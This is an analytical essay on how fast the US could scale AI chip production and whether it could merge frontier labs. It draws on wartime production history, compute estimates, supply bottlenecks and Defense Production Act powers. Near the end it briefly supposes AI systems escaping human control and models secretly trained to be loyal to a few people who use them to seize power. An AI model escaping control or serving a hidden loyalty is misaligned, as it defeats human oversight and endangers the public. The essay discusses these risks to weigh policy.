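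Willow Run, the bomber plant that Ford began building near Detroit in the spring of 1941, shows how long a new factory can take to reach high output, even with ample money. Ford planned from the start to make B-24s on an automotive assembly line, and had trouble adapting its methods to aircraft. In 1942 it completed 24 bombers, while the established San Diego plant made 1,123. By April 1944 Willow Run was producing about one an hour on two nine-hour shifts, six days a week, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. It had fewer workers than the year before, partly because Ford had moved some of the work to subcontractors. But national aircraft production had already peaked in March. Over the war, Willow Run made 6,792 B-24s, slightly more than San Diego's 6,725.

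Liberty ships, a standard cargo design, made up most of the merchant tonnage in 1943. Builders relied on new shipyards, where workers welded large sections indoors and cranes then lifted them onto the hull. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, gives the labor and time for the first and last ships at the four largest yards:

| Yard | Thousand labor hours, first ship | Last ship | Days to build, first ship | Last ship |
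|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship, Los Angeles | 1,735 | 475 | 273 | 48 |
| Richmond No. 2, California | 1,164 | 352 | 159 | 27 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield, Baltimore | 1,199 | 465 | 244 | 40 |
| Oregon | 1,058 | 530 | 253 | 25 |

Across the whole program, a Liberty ship took an average of 592,000 labor hours to build, according to SS John W. Brown's *The Yards That Built Liberty Ships*. One ship at Richmond was built in seven days, but that was a publicity stunt.

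Synthetic rubber came almost entirely from new plants. At Institute, West Virginia, construction of what became the largest government plant began in April 1942, and the plant shipped its first rubber on March 31, 1943. Nearly 7,000 men built it, working 12-hour days, seven days a week, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia. This is the most encouraging wartime case for building chip factories quickly, because a plant for a complicated industrial process went from bare ground to a product in under a year. But chemists already knew how to make the rubber, and the plants needed far less precision than a modern chip factory does.

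### Did the war make factories more productive?

Economists long treated Liberty ships as a model case of learning by doing, in which workers and managers become more efficient simply by producing more. Early studies found that each doubling of a yard's total output cut the labor needed per ship by 12–24%. If chipmakers learned at a similar rate, a big government order would partly pay for itself by making later chips cheaper.

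Thompson found explanations other than learning in the records of Calship. The yard laid its first keel in May 1941, when much of the yard was unfinished, so the first ships took far more labor. The government then kept adding cranes, welding equipment and space for prefabrication, and eventually invested about three times what it had approved for the original yard. Quality also fell. Workers earned bonuses for speed, and more than a tenth of all Liberty ships developed fractures. After accounting for these changes, Thompson's draft attributed almost none of the productivity gain to learning. The published version (2001) is more cautious. It concludes that estimates of learning are sensitive to the new data on capital and that yards achieved part of the gain at the expense of quality.

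In a broader criticism, the economic historian Alexander Field estimates in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023) that manufacturers' total factor productivity, their output relative to the labor and capital they used, fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025), he attributes this mainly to the sudden change in what factories made. A bomber plant gets more efficient with every B-24, but when it switches to the B-29, it has to stop production and replace its machine tools, and its workers have to start learning again. Productivity could therefore be lower at the end of such a program even if costs fell in almost every month.

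This is hard to measure. A B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24, and nobody can say exactly how much of the difference came from better performance and how much from inflation. Field considers the estimates for individual war years less certain than the decline of 1.4% a year from 1941 to 1948.

*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024) finds that government demand made aircraft plants more productive. Officials may have sent orders to the plants that were improving fastest, so Ilzetzki looks at changes in demand that came from military strategy, such as a greater need for bombers than for fighters. In the paper's 2023 draft, a 1% increase in demand raised productivity at the average plant by about a third of a percent. Plants already short of workers or machine time improved most, by adopting production lines, outsourcing work and reducing absenteeism.

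Both findings can be true, because Ilzetzki follows production of a given aircraft, while Field covers all of manufacturing and includes the disruption from switching products. I expect smaller gains for AI chips than Ilzetzki found for aircraft. Aircraft makers could improve a great deal by moving from near-handmade production to assembly lines, but chip factories are already among the most automated in the world. Switching products would still cause disruption, since Nvidia introduces new chips almost every year. In 2024, a design flaw delayed its Blackwell chips by several months.

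### Vaccines and artillery shells

Covid vaccines are the best recent example of a fast production ramp. The US government paid companies to build capacity and start production before regulators approved the vaccines, so the companies did not have to risk their own money on a vaccine that might fail. Worldwide output rose from almost nothing in late 2020 to about 11 billion doses in 2021. Manufacturers did much of this production in existing drug plants.

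Even so, the program started slowly. The government had aimed for 300 million doses by January 2021, but by the end of that month Pfizer and Moderna had released about 64 million. Priority orders moved American vaccine makers ahead of other customers for filters and plastic bags, but manufacturers abroad complained that they could not get enough of these supplies.

Artillery shells are a better guide to what a government can do without a wartime economy. The United States made about 14,000 155 mm shells a month when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It set a goal of 100,000 a month by October 2025, but that summer it was making about 40,000. The casings need specialized forging equipment, and the country had not made TNT since 1986. The Army did not order a new TNT plant until November 2024. Nearly tripling output took more than three years, even though a shell is far simpler than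 an AI chip.

### Davidson's estimate for chips

In the 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson asks how fast chip production could grow after governments and companies "wake up" to the value of advanced AI. He assumes they would then pay almost any price, so production would be the limit.

His growth rates are continuously compounded, so they are lower than the equivalent annual rates. At a continuous rate *r*, output after a year is e^*r* times as large, so a rate of 40% means an increase of 49%. The table converts his figures to annual rates.

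| Evidence | Continuous rate | Increase in one year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions in the Second World War, most countries | 20–45% | 22–57% | 1.5–3.5 years |
| US munitions | up to 80% | up to 123% | as little as 10 months |
| Revenue of TSMC, which makes most advanced chips | 14–29% | 15–34% | 2.4–5 years |
| Number of chip factories, if it doubles in the time needed to build one | 14–35% | 15–41% | 2–5 years |
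| Davidson's central estimate | 22% | 25% | 3.2 years |

Davidson lowers the munitions figures to 20–30%, because many arms makers refitted existing factories and nobody can refit a car plant to make cutting-edge chips. He also lowers the range for chip factories to 10–25%, since it seems optimistic to assume that every factory could help create another in the time it takes to build one. He rounds TSMC's range to 15–30%. The average of the three midpoints is about 22%. He would be surprised by anything below 10% or above 40%, and calls the numbers in this part of his report "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

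If yearly chip output grows at a continuous rate of 22%, it triples in five years, adding half an order of magnitude (OOM). At 80%, it rises 55-fold, or 1.7 OOMs. Aircraft output grew at a continuous rate of 69% from 1940 to 1944, but no American industry sustained such a rate once it was large. AI hardware now brings in many hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so it resembles the aircraft industry of 1943 more than that of 1940.

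### AI chips have grown much faster than 22%

Davidson's rate covers only the number of chips, because he counts improvements in each chip separately. Performance per chip improved about 1.4-fold a year between Nvidia's H100 and its B300, so the 2.5-fold yearly growth in the computing power of newly sold chips implies that their number grew about 1.8-fold a year. Spending has grown about 1.7-fold a year. Both figures are rough averages, and they come from different samples, but both imply continuous growth of 50–60% a year, more than twice Davidson's central estimate and well above his upper limit.

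The number of chips has grown about as fast as spending, so higher prices don't seem to explain the boom so far, though that may be changing. If computer prices rose for a whole year as fast as they did in the third quarter of 2026, spending growth of 68% would buy only 49% more hardware, a continuously compounded rate of 40%.

TSMC's overall growth looks much closer to what Davidson expected. Its revenue rose from $69 billion in 2023 to $122 billion in 2025, a continuous growth rate of 28% a year. The number of wafers, the silicon discs on which it makes chips, rose only 25% over the same period, from about 12 million to 15 million, which returned it to its 2022 level. Revenue per wafer rose by about 40%. Some of this came from higher prices and some from a shift to more advanced wafers. Separating the two is hard for the same reason that comparing a B-29 with a B-24 is.

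AI chip production could grow faster than TSMC as a whole because it took capacity from other products. AI chips rose from about 6% of TSMC's revenue in 2023 to just under a fifth in 2025, and revenue from them grew roughly fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of that growth came from AI's larger share and one third from TSMC's overall growth. Market demand in effect converted factories from phones to AI without government direction.

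This conversion can't go on for long. TSMC's two most advanced types of production line brought in about 60% of its wafer revenue in 2025. If a government had reserved all of these lines for AI, output of AI processors might have tripled. The possible increase has probably shrunk to about a doubling since then. Once AI uses all of the lines, output of AI chips can grow only as fast as total advanced chip production. Davidson's 22% was much too low for the past three years, but it may be about right for a mobilization that starts when AI already uses most of the advanced factories.

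### Where a mobilization would have to wait

Data centers themselves are relatively quick to build. In 2024 xAI set up its first Colossus cluster in about four months, inside an existing factory building in Memphis. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that data centers take an average of 24 months to go from project approval to first operation in the United States, and 22 months in the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200s by December.

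The equipment inside and around the building often takes longer. The table gives typical lead times from 2025 and 2026.

| Item | Lead time | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Data center | 4 months in an existing building, about 2 years on empty land | Faster permits, more shifts |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory | About 1 year to add lines | Money |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 2 years for a new plant | Converting ordinary memory lines, purchase guarantees |
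| Machines for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which print the finest patterns | 12–18 months | Money, but slowly |
| Leading-edge chip factory | About 2 years in Taiwan, 3–5 elsewhere | Permits, more shifts, experienced staff |
| Large transformer | 2–3 years | Priority orders, money for new plants |
| Largest gas turbines | Up to 6 years | Priority orders, smaller turbines |
| Grid connection | 1–7 years | New rules, on-site power |

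Packaging is probably the part of chip production that money could expand fastest. TSMC more than doubled its packaging capacity in 2024 and roughly doubled it again in 2025, because it could install new lines in existing buildings. Memory makers have also been converting some of their ordinary production to memory for AI chips, which has made memory for phones and laptops scarcer. A government could get them to convert more by limiting the production of consumer electronics, much as the Roosevelt administration stopped civilian car production. Voters might tolerate a shortage of new phones more readily than gasoline rationing, although businesses also need computers.

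Production of EUV machines would be harder to increase. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. It shipped 44 in 2024 and depends on the German company Zeiss for the mirrors. A large order would encourage both to expand, but they would first have to train people and build their own production equipment. American priority orders do not bind either company in Europe, TSMC in Taiwan, or the two largest memory makers in South Korea. The US government would have to offer those companies money or reach an agreement with their governments.

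Building a new chip factory would be the slowest way to add compute. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in April 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024, even though it already made the same kind of chip in Taiwan. Builders could save time by working around the clock, as they did at Institute, West Virginia, but longer hours would not raise a finished factory's output, because chip factories already run day and night. An advanced wafer takes about three months to process, and packaging, testing and assembly take several more weeks.

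Priority orders are most useful for power equipment. A national project that gets turbines and transformers first may save years, but a hospital or an ordinary power plant then waits longer. The speed of a grid connection depends more on rules than on manufacturing. Utilities can connect a data center sooner if it agrees to cut its demand on the few days when the grid is strained, or if it brings its own generators.

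Suppose the US government started a mobilization in January 2027 and met no serious political resistance. In the first year, it could add compute mainly by diverting advanced wafers and memory from other products and by expanding packaging. New memory plants and data centers would start to help in 2028 and 2029. Chips from factories ordered at the start would arrive around 2030, or later if the lithography machines were late. A takeoff that lasted only one or two years would end before those factories delivered any chips.

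### If the crisis also cuts off Taiwan

A war over Taiwan that set off a national project would also stop most production of advanced AI chips, because TSMC makes nearly all of the leading processors, mostly on the island. The closest precedent is probably the loss of natural rubber in 1942, when Japan's conquest of Southeast Asia cut off 97% of the U.S. supply within months (Field, 2023, *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*).

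In April 1942, the United States had a stockpile of about 634,000 tons of rubber, roughly ten months of consumption at the 1941 rate. It then rationed gasoline, largely to save tires, and built 51 synthetic rubber plants. By 1944 these plants made almost as much rubber as the country used. But manufacturers still had to blend synthetic rubber with natural rubber for most products, and the country nearly ran out of natural rubber that year.

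Unlike rubber, chips are not consumed when used. If deliveries stopped today, the world would keep about 50 million H100-equivalents, minus a few percent a year for failures. Companies could go on training models, but computing capacity, which now grows 2.6-fold a year, would stop growing. It would be 0.4 orders of magnitude below the previous trend after one year and 0.8 after two. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidating American compute would bring a four- to fivefold gain, which would make up for about a year and a half of lost growth.

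Some production would survive. TSMC's first Arizona factory started making Blackwell processors in October 2025. TSMC originally planned for it to make 20,000 wafers a month, and each wafer yields perhaps 22 finished B300-class chips. If the government reserved the whole factory for AI, the factory could make about 5 million of these chips a year, equivalent to 13 million H100s. The world has probably added around 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so this one factory could in theory replace more than 40% of that. Intel and Samsung also have advanced factories outside Taiwan, but engineers would need a year or more to adapt an existing chip design to them.

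The Arizona factory could not finish those chips alone. It has been sending processors to Taiwan for packaging, and the packaging company Amkor does not expect its new Arizona plant to start production until 2028. Intel could package some of the chips sooner. Memory would be another weak point, because Micron, the only large American producer, makes much of its high-bandwidth memory in Taiwan, and a war could also disrupt shipping from South Korea. I therefore treat 13 million as an upper limit and expect much less in the first year.

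A government can prepare for the loss of a critical supply more cheaply than it can respond to it. According to Field, the United States could have stockpiled enough natural rubber to replace the entire wartime output of synthetic rubber, at a fraction of the cost of the synthetic rubber plants. AI chips are poorly suited to stockpiling because newer ones soon make them obsolete and companies already use every chip they can get. Spare memory and packaging equipment outside Taiwan would be more useful.

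Officials would also have to act before the danger was obvious. Jesse Jones, who controlled federal lending, canceled the first synthetic rubber program in February 1941 because he didn't want to spend public money on "expensive plants" without an extraordinary emergency. The plant at Institute, West Virginia, took about a year to build, so plants started in February 1941 could have been running by the spring of 1942, when the last shipments of natural rubber arrived. To have replacements for Taiwan's chip factories running by the time their supply stopped, a government would have to start three to five years ahead.

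## Merging rival labs as a one-time gain in compute

New chip factories would take years to help a national project. A merger could enlarge the leading lab within weeks or months, because the chips are already running. The compute multiplier measures the gain:

multiplier = compute of the merged project ÷ compute of the largest lab before the merger

In AI 2027, OpenBrain takes over its rivals' chips and goes from 20% to 50% of world compute, a 2.5-fold increase (0.4 orders of magnitude). Berg and Ho give a multiplier of four to five in a footnote but don't show the calculation. More recent data suggest a multiplier of about 3.5.

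### Who has the chips

Epoch AI estimates how much compute five American labs used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The table starts with OpenAI, which probably had the most, and adds the other labs one at a time. The last column converts the multiplier into time, using the fourfold annual growth of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and 2025.

| Labs in the project | Million H100-equivalents | Multiplier | Months of growth |
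|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1 | 0 |
| + Anthropic | 2.93 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| + Google DeepMind | 4.52 | 2.6 | 8 |
| + Meta Superintelligence Labs | 5.51 | 3.2 | 10 |
| + SpaceXAI | 6.13 | 3.5 | 11 |

The eleven-month gain is close to Berg and Ho's estimate of about a year, but the data are also consistent with a smaller gain. Google DeepMind may have had as many as 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which would make it the lab with the most compute and lower the multiplier to 2.8. The gain also depends on which lab hosts the project, since the lab with the most chips may not have the best models. A project built around Anthropic would have five times Anthropic's compute.

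OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Google and Amazon as Anthropic's. A government that merged the two labs would take over their leases and have to either keep paying the rent or take the data centers as well.

A government would gain more compute by targeting the companies that own it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is about 14 million H100-equivalents, including some not yet installed, or eight times what OpenAI used. But much of this capacity runs cloud services for other businesses or recommendation systems for Instagram and YouTube.

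Google could increase DeepMind's compute about 2.5-fold without a merger, as much as OpenBrain's grows in AI 2027, by giving DeepMind all of its computing capacity. Google had around 4 million H100-equivalents in operation, by Epoch AI's estimate, and DeepMind used fewer than half of them. To give DeepMind the rest, Google would have to cut off its cloud customers, including Anthropic, and cripple its advertising business.

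### Why it works only once

A merger only moves existing chips, so it can multiply the leading lab's compute by at most one divided by that lab's share of the world total. OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so a project that took every AI chip on Earth would have seven to ten times as much as OpenAI. If the leading lab's share were 30%, the limit would be 3.3 times.

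The leaders' shares of compute are probably rising. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can outbid other buyers because they earn more from each chip. Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the two labs are getting about a third of the capacity coming online in 2026. If each held 30% of the world's compute in 2028, merging them would only double the leader's compute.

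Doubling compute could still save a good deal of time if growth had slowed by then. It equals six months of growth if compute grows fourfold a year, but nine months if it grows 2.5-fold a year, the current growth rate of sales of new computing capacity.

Labs have also started to pool compute by contract. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. A project built around Anthropic would already have access to those chips.

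Keeping the advantage is harder than gaining it. The merged project stays 3.5 times ahead only if it also gets the chips that all five labs would have bought later. Suppose it takes over their existing chips but then buys only as many new ones as OpenAI would have bought alone:

| | OpenAI without a merger (millions) | Merged project (millions) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the merger | 1.7 | 6.1 | 3.5 |
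| One year later | 7.0 | 11.4 | 1.6 |
| Two years later | 27.9 | 32.3 | 1.2 |

Because compute grows so quickly, the seized chips would soon make up a small part of the total. To keep its lead, the project would need as much money for new chips as five competing companies had been raising. That money may be hard to find. jhallard's blog post *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* argues that even a credible threat of nationalization would lower valuations across the industry and put existing orders for compute in doubt. If the government didn't replace the lost investment, the world would end up with fewer chips than it would have had without the merger.

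### Getting the chips to work together

The five labs use different hardware. OpenAI relies mainly on Nvidia chips and DeepMind on Google's TPUs. Anthropic uses both, along with Amazon's Trainium2. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Trainium2 accounts for about half of Anthropic's power capacity. H100-equivalents compare chips by their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, so they ignore differences in memory, networking and software.

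A large training run normally uses one type of chip, because slower chips hold up faster ones and engineers write specialized code for each type. If the project's largest run used only Nvidia chips, it could draw on the compute of OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI and part of Anthropic. Together they had roughly 3.4 to 4 million H100-equivalents, which lowers the multiplier to about two. The TPUs and Trainium chips could still run experiments, generate training data and serve customers.

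Serving customers leaves fewer chips for research, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the multiplier. In 2025, OpenAI used half its compute, or 0.87 million H100-equivalents, for research and training. If the other labs divided theirs the same way, the merged project would have 3.1 million for research, still 3.5 times as many as OpenAI had. If it shut down every product, it would have 6.1 million, or seven times as many, but it would have no revenue. Some chips would be hard to redirect because cloud companies use them to run the labs' models for their own customers, and a lab may have no control over that hardware. These chips made up about 10% of Anthropic's compute.

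The chips are also far apart. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, one of the largest sites at the end of 2025, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, less than 8% of the five labs' total. Some of the newest capacity is even more scattered. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that both labs are looking for sites of 20–30 megawatts while they wait for larger ones. Such a site might hold 20,000 H100-equivalents. If a training run had to stay in one place, merging the labs would let the project choose the best site but would not make a bigger run possible.

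Developers can spread a training run over several sites, though. In the usual method, each site keeps a copy of the model, trains it on different data, and exchanges updates with the other sites after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, an update is 2 terabytes. A link that carries 10 terabits a second could send it in 1.6 seconds, while a step in a large run takes several seconds or more. Distance adds only hundredths of a second, so the main requirement is enough fiber between them.

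Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023, and OpenAI also used several to train GPT-4.5. Both companies planned their networks for this. A merged project would have to connect campuses that competitors had built separately, and arranging new fiber could take longer than the merger itself.

Exchanging updates less often would reduce the need for fiber. In 2023, DeepMind researchers trained a model on eight separate groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than usual, with no loss of quality, but their largest model had only 400 million parameters. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model across three continents. That run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a five-thousandth of Grok 3's total, so it is weak evidence of how the technique would work at the frontier.

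Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites, because each site can generate attempts at practice tasks separately and mostly needs to receive updated copies of the model. Experiments are easier still, since each one can stay at a single site. A merged project could use most of its chips productively even with poor connections between sites. In the first year, its largest single run would probably be two or three times as large as the leader could have managed alone, but its research could gain more.

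### Keeping the researchers

The government can transfer a data center without its staff's consent, but it can't make them work hard. jhallard, who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier lab, thinks a handful of researchers make the difference between a leading lab and an average one. Many of them are already rich, and California's ban on non-compete agreements lets them leave for a rival. Much of what they know isn't written down, so the government couldn't seize it.

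Meta's experience suggests that putting talented people and plenty of chips in the same company isn't enough to make it a leading lab. Meta hired top researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind with packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but in early 2026 it still ranked behind the leading American labs.

In jhallard's fictional account of the government coercing Anthropic, the slowdown starts before anyone resigns. Staff work fewer late nights and write more documents to protect themselves. Three or four key people then leave within a month, and the company has to reorganize. Because only one lab is coerced in this scenario, researchers who leave can join a competitor. If the government merged all the leading labs, researchers would have fewer places to go, although they could still retire, move abroad or start something new. Some might also prefer a national project to a company, as many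 physicists did during the Second World War.

Security rules would push more people out. In AI 2027, most of OpenBrain's staff get their clearances, but the company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views, and people sympathetic to AI safety, who officials fear might become whistleblowers. The screening misses one spy. Losing the staff does limited damage because AI already does so much of the work.

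Automating research may make a later merger easier. jhallard argues that a lab is hard to coerce while it depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers, but looks more like an ordinary defense contractor once 15 executives oversee automated research. A government that waited would face less resistance from staff, but it would gain less compute if the leading lab's share of the total had grown in the meantime.

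The country would also lose competition between labs. OpenAI bet early on models that reason at length before answering, while other labs made different bets. Suppose five labs each pursue a different idea with an independent 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 67%, compared with 20% for a merged project that backs only one idea. The merged project could fund all five, but its managers would have to keep paying for ideas they expected to fail, and no rival would embarrass them if they chose badly.

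### What pooled knowledge could add

A merger would also combine the labs' secrets. If the rivals knew three compute-saving training techniques that the leader did not, and each gave a 20% gain in effective compute, together they would raise the leader's effective compute 1.7-fold. With 3.5 times the chips, the total gain would be sixfold.

Nobody outside the labs knows how much they would gain by sharing their techniques. The leading American labs are close in ability, perhaps because they know mostly the same things, in which case sharing would add little. But each may instead have different advantages that roughly cancel out, and then sharing could add a lot. Some techniques also depend on a particular model design and would be hard to transfer. A simpler gain is that everyone in a merged project could use the best internal model. According to jhallard, xAI's staff used Anthropic's Claude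 for programming until Anthropic cut them off.

Ending duplicated experiments could help the country even without new chips. Suppose each of five labs runs 100 experiments of equal size, of which 60 are the same at every lab and 40 are unique. Together the labs run 500 experiments, but only 260 different ones. A merged project could use the same chips to run 500 different experiments, nearly twice as many. The real gain would be smaller, because labs already learn from published papers and from each other's former employees, and because repeating a surprising result is often worthwhile.

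A simple model makes it possible to weigh extra chips against lost researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

The table applies it to a merger that multiplies research compute by 3.5. All figures are relative to the leading lab before the merger.

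| Research labor after the merger | Speed of software progress |
|---|---|
| 3.5 times as much | 3.5 |
| Twice as much | 2.6 |
| The same | 1.8 |
| Half as much | 1.2 |
| 36% as much | 1.0 |

By this formula, the project would be slower than the leader had been only if it lost almost two thirds of the leader's research labor and gained none from the other labs. "Labor" includes work by AI, and time spent on meetings and security reviews would count as lost labor. The formula's weakness is that it treats researchers as interchangeable. If jhallard is right that a few people matter far more than the rest, losing 10% of the staff could remove much more than 10% of the labor.

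Secrecy inside the project would reduce these gains. Security officers would want to keep teams from knowing each other's work, to limit what one spy could steal. But separated teams can't share techniques and may unknowingly repeat each other's experiments. In the Manhattan Project, General Leslie Groves wanted strict separation between teams, while Robert Oppenheimer insisted on open discussion among the scientists at Los Alamos.

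### One Western project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the most systematic treatment of whether a merger would be a good idea. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, finds the answer very unclear, but its best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power.

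The main speed-related argument for merging labs is that pooled compute would give the United States a longer lead over China, so it could slow down when AI became dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own labs, and might do it more efficiently. It might also try to slow US AI development, for example by blockading Taiwan. And a government that had justified the project as a race would find it politically awkward to pause while it was ahead.

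Some opponents of a merger expect bureaucracy to slow the project so much that the extra compute wouldn't matter. By Greenblatt's formula, that would take a very large loss of productivity, but large government programs have had losses that large before. People who think AI is advancing too fast might welcome the delay, as long as China didn't use it to catch up.

The security case for a merger is uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and better access to government expertise. But Forethought points out that it would also be a more tempting target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious. A very large project would also have more employees and buildings to watch. The government could instead require strong security at several companies and help them pay for it. Forethought expects a merger to do more against weaker thieves than against China, which has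 the skill and motive to keep trying.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, which can tempt them to cut corners on safety. It would also reduce the number of projects that could lose control of an AI. If each of five projects had an independent 10% chance of building an AI that escaped human control, there would be a 41% chance that at least one did. The chances are not independent, though, since the labs use similar methods and learn from each other's mistakes. Competition can also improve safety, because companies examine each other's models, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to attract customers who want reliable products. Forethought thinks regulation could control much of the remaining pressure to race.

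Forethought sees concentration of power as the greatest danger. When there are several labs, people outside each one have the expertise and incentive to expose its misconduct, and competition forces each lab to sell its best models or lose customers. A single project could keep its best models for itself and the government. A few people could also more easily train a model to be secretly loyal to them and use it to seize power.

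The risk might be smaller if many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and if Congress limited what the project itself could do. Forethought doubts that these measures would be enough, because a government can repeal a rule more easily than it can bring back competitors. The rules would also have to restrain an organization that might by then be more capable than anyone trying to enforce them.

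Patel's forecast weakens this case against merging, since power would already be highly concentrated if two companies controlled most of the world's compute. But the case still has some force, because customers, journalists and officials who distrust one company could turn to the other, and each company would have a reason to report what the other is doing.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers having several governments develop AGI together. That could stop any one government from controlling the result, but the governments would have to agree on who could use the models and who could shut them down. A more modest option is to pool chips without merging the labs, as Anthropic and SpaceXAI have done by contract. A single government could rent capacity from several companies for one large training run and give all of them the resulting model to develop further.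 That run would get much of the extra compute a merger would provide, and the companies would remain competitors.

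## Legal powers to direct or take over AI companies

A president could not simply order the leading AI labs to merge. Under current law, the government can require companies to fill its orders first, demand information from them, and choose its own suppliers. Its broadest power to seize private property for defense expired in 1953.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950 to supply the Korean War. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a federal spending watchdog, Congress let four of the act's seven original titles expire in 1953, including those that allowed the government to requisition property and control wages and prices. Titles I, III and VII survive, but Congress has to keep renewing them, and they lapsed for several weeks in late 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), which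 became law in September as part of a stopgap spending bill, extended them only to December 11, 2026.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president put defense orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities. A company that receives a priority order normally has to fill it before its other orders, and it passes the priority on to its own suppliers. The company has a few weeks at most to accept or reject the order, and the act protects it from lawsuits by the customers it keeps waiting. The Pentagon places around 300,000 of these orders a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* gives examples of the act's use ranging from missiles to baby formula.

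Allocation lets the government decide who gets a scarce product. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must first find that the product is scarce and essential to defense, and that meeting defense needs in any other way would badly disrupt civilian supply. The government used this power in 2020 to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country.

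Title III pays for new capacity through loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and subsidies. Subsidies and purchases of more than $50 million for a single shortage need an act of Congress, but presidents regularly waive this rule. In April 2026 Trump waived it in five orders on energy, including one on grid equipment. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a more recent payment, for a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York.

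Funding for the act is small by the standards of AI. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion since fiscal 2020. The Pentagon asked for $30.4 billion for 2027, with large sums for chemicals, minerals and munitions. At $32,000 per H100-equivalent, the entire request would buy about 950,000 H100-equivalents, less than two thirds of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government collect information from industry, and President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report their safety tests. It also gives competing companies a defense against antitrust claims when they cooperate under government supervision, as medical suppliers did during the pandemic. This second power does not expire, and AI labs could use it to pool chips without merging if the attorney general agreed there was no other reasonable way to achieve the purpose.

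Congress has gradually broadened the Defense Production Act's definition of national defense, as Levin (2025) told a House hearing. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, calls the result a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April would allow Title I orders only in a declared emergency, which is a weak limit because the president can declare one. The bill would also end any control of civilian distribution after a year, or about 18 months with an extension, but a fast takeoff might be over by then.

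### Could one company get another's data centers?

In the scenario AI 2027, the president uses the Defense Production Act (DPA) to move rival companies' chips to OpenBrain, and the companies don't sue. If they sued, the government would have a weak case, because the part of the act that came closest to allowing a forced transfer expired in 1953.

Title I might still let OpenBrain use the chips. The Pentagon would sign a contract with OpenBrain and give the contract the top priority rating. OpenBrain would then place its own priority orders with cloud companies, which would have to serve it before their other customers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so the government could move computing capacity from one to the other without taking either company's property. The government would have to pay roughly the market price, and the arrangement would end with the contract.

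Chips that a company uses only for itself are harder for the government to access. Under Commerce Department rules, a company can generally refuse a priority order for something it provides only for its own use, unless the department directs otherwise. The department can also issue an allocation order that diverts a facility to another purpose. Using that power to stop Meta from training its own models would be drastic, and Meta would probably challenge it in court.

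One seizure power from the period survives. The Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the president order goods for the armed forces and take over the plant of a company that refuses to supply them. When the DPA lapsed during the Gulf crisis, President George H. W. Bush relied partly on this law to keep military orders moving. But the 1948 law covers "articles or materials", so the government would have to persuade a court that computing time is one or the other.

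### Compensation, courts and Congress

If the government takes property, the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay just compensation, usually the market value. OpenAI's four main American rivals used about 4.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At $32,000 each, that many chips would cost $140 billion before depreciation, more than ten times what Congress has provided for the Defense Production Act since 2020.

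The government could owe more if it also interrupted a lab's business. In 1949 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay an Omaha laundry for the customers it lost while the Army was running its plant. Companies have a weaker claim when government orders merely displace theirs. In 1923 the Court ruled that the government owed nothing to a customer who lost a favorable contract when the government requisitioned a steel mill's output. A lab that lost rented chips to a national project might also get nothing.

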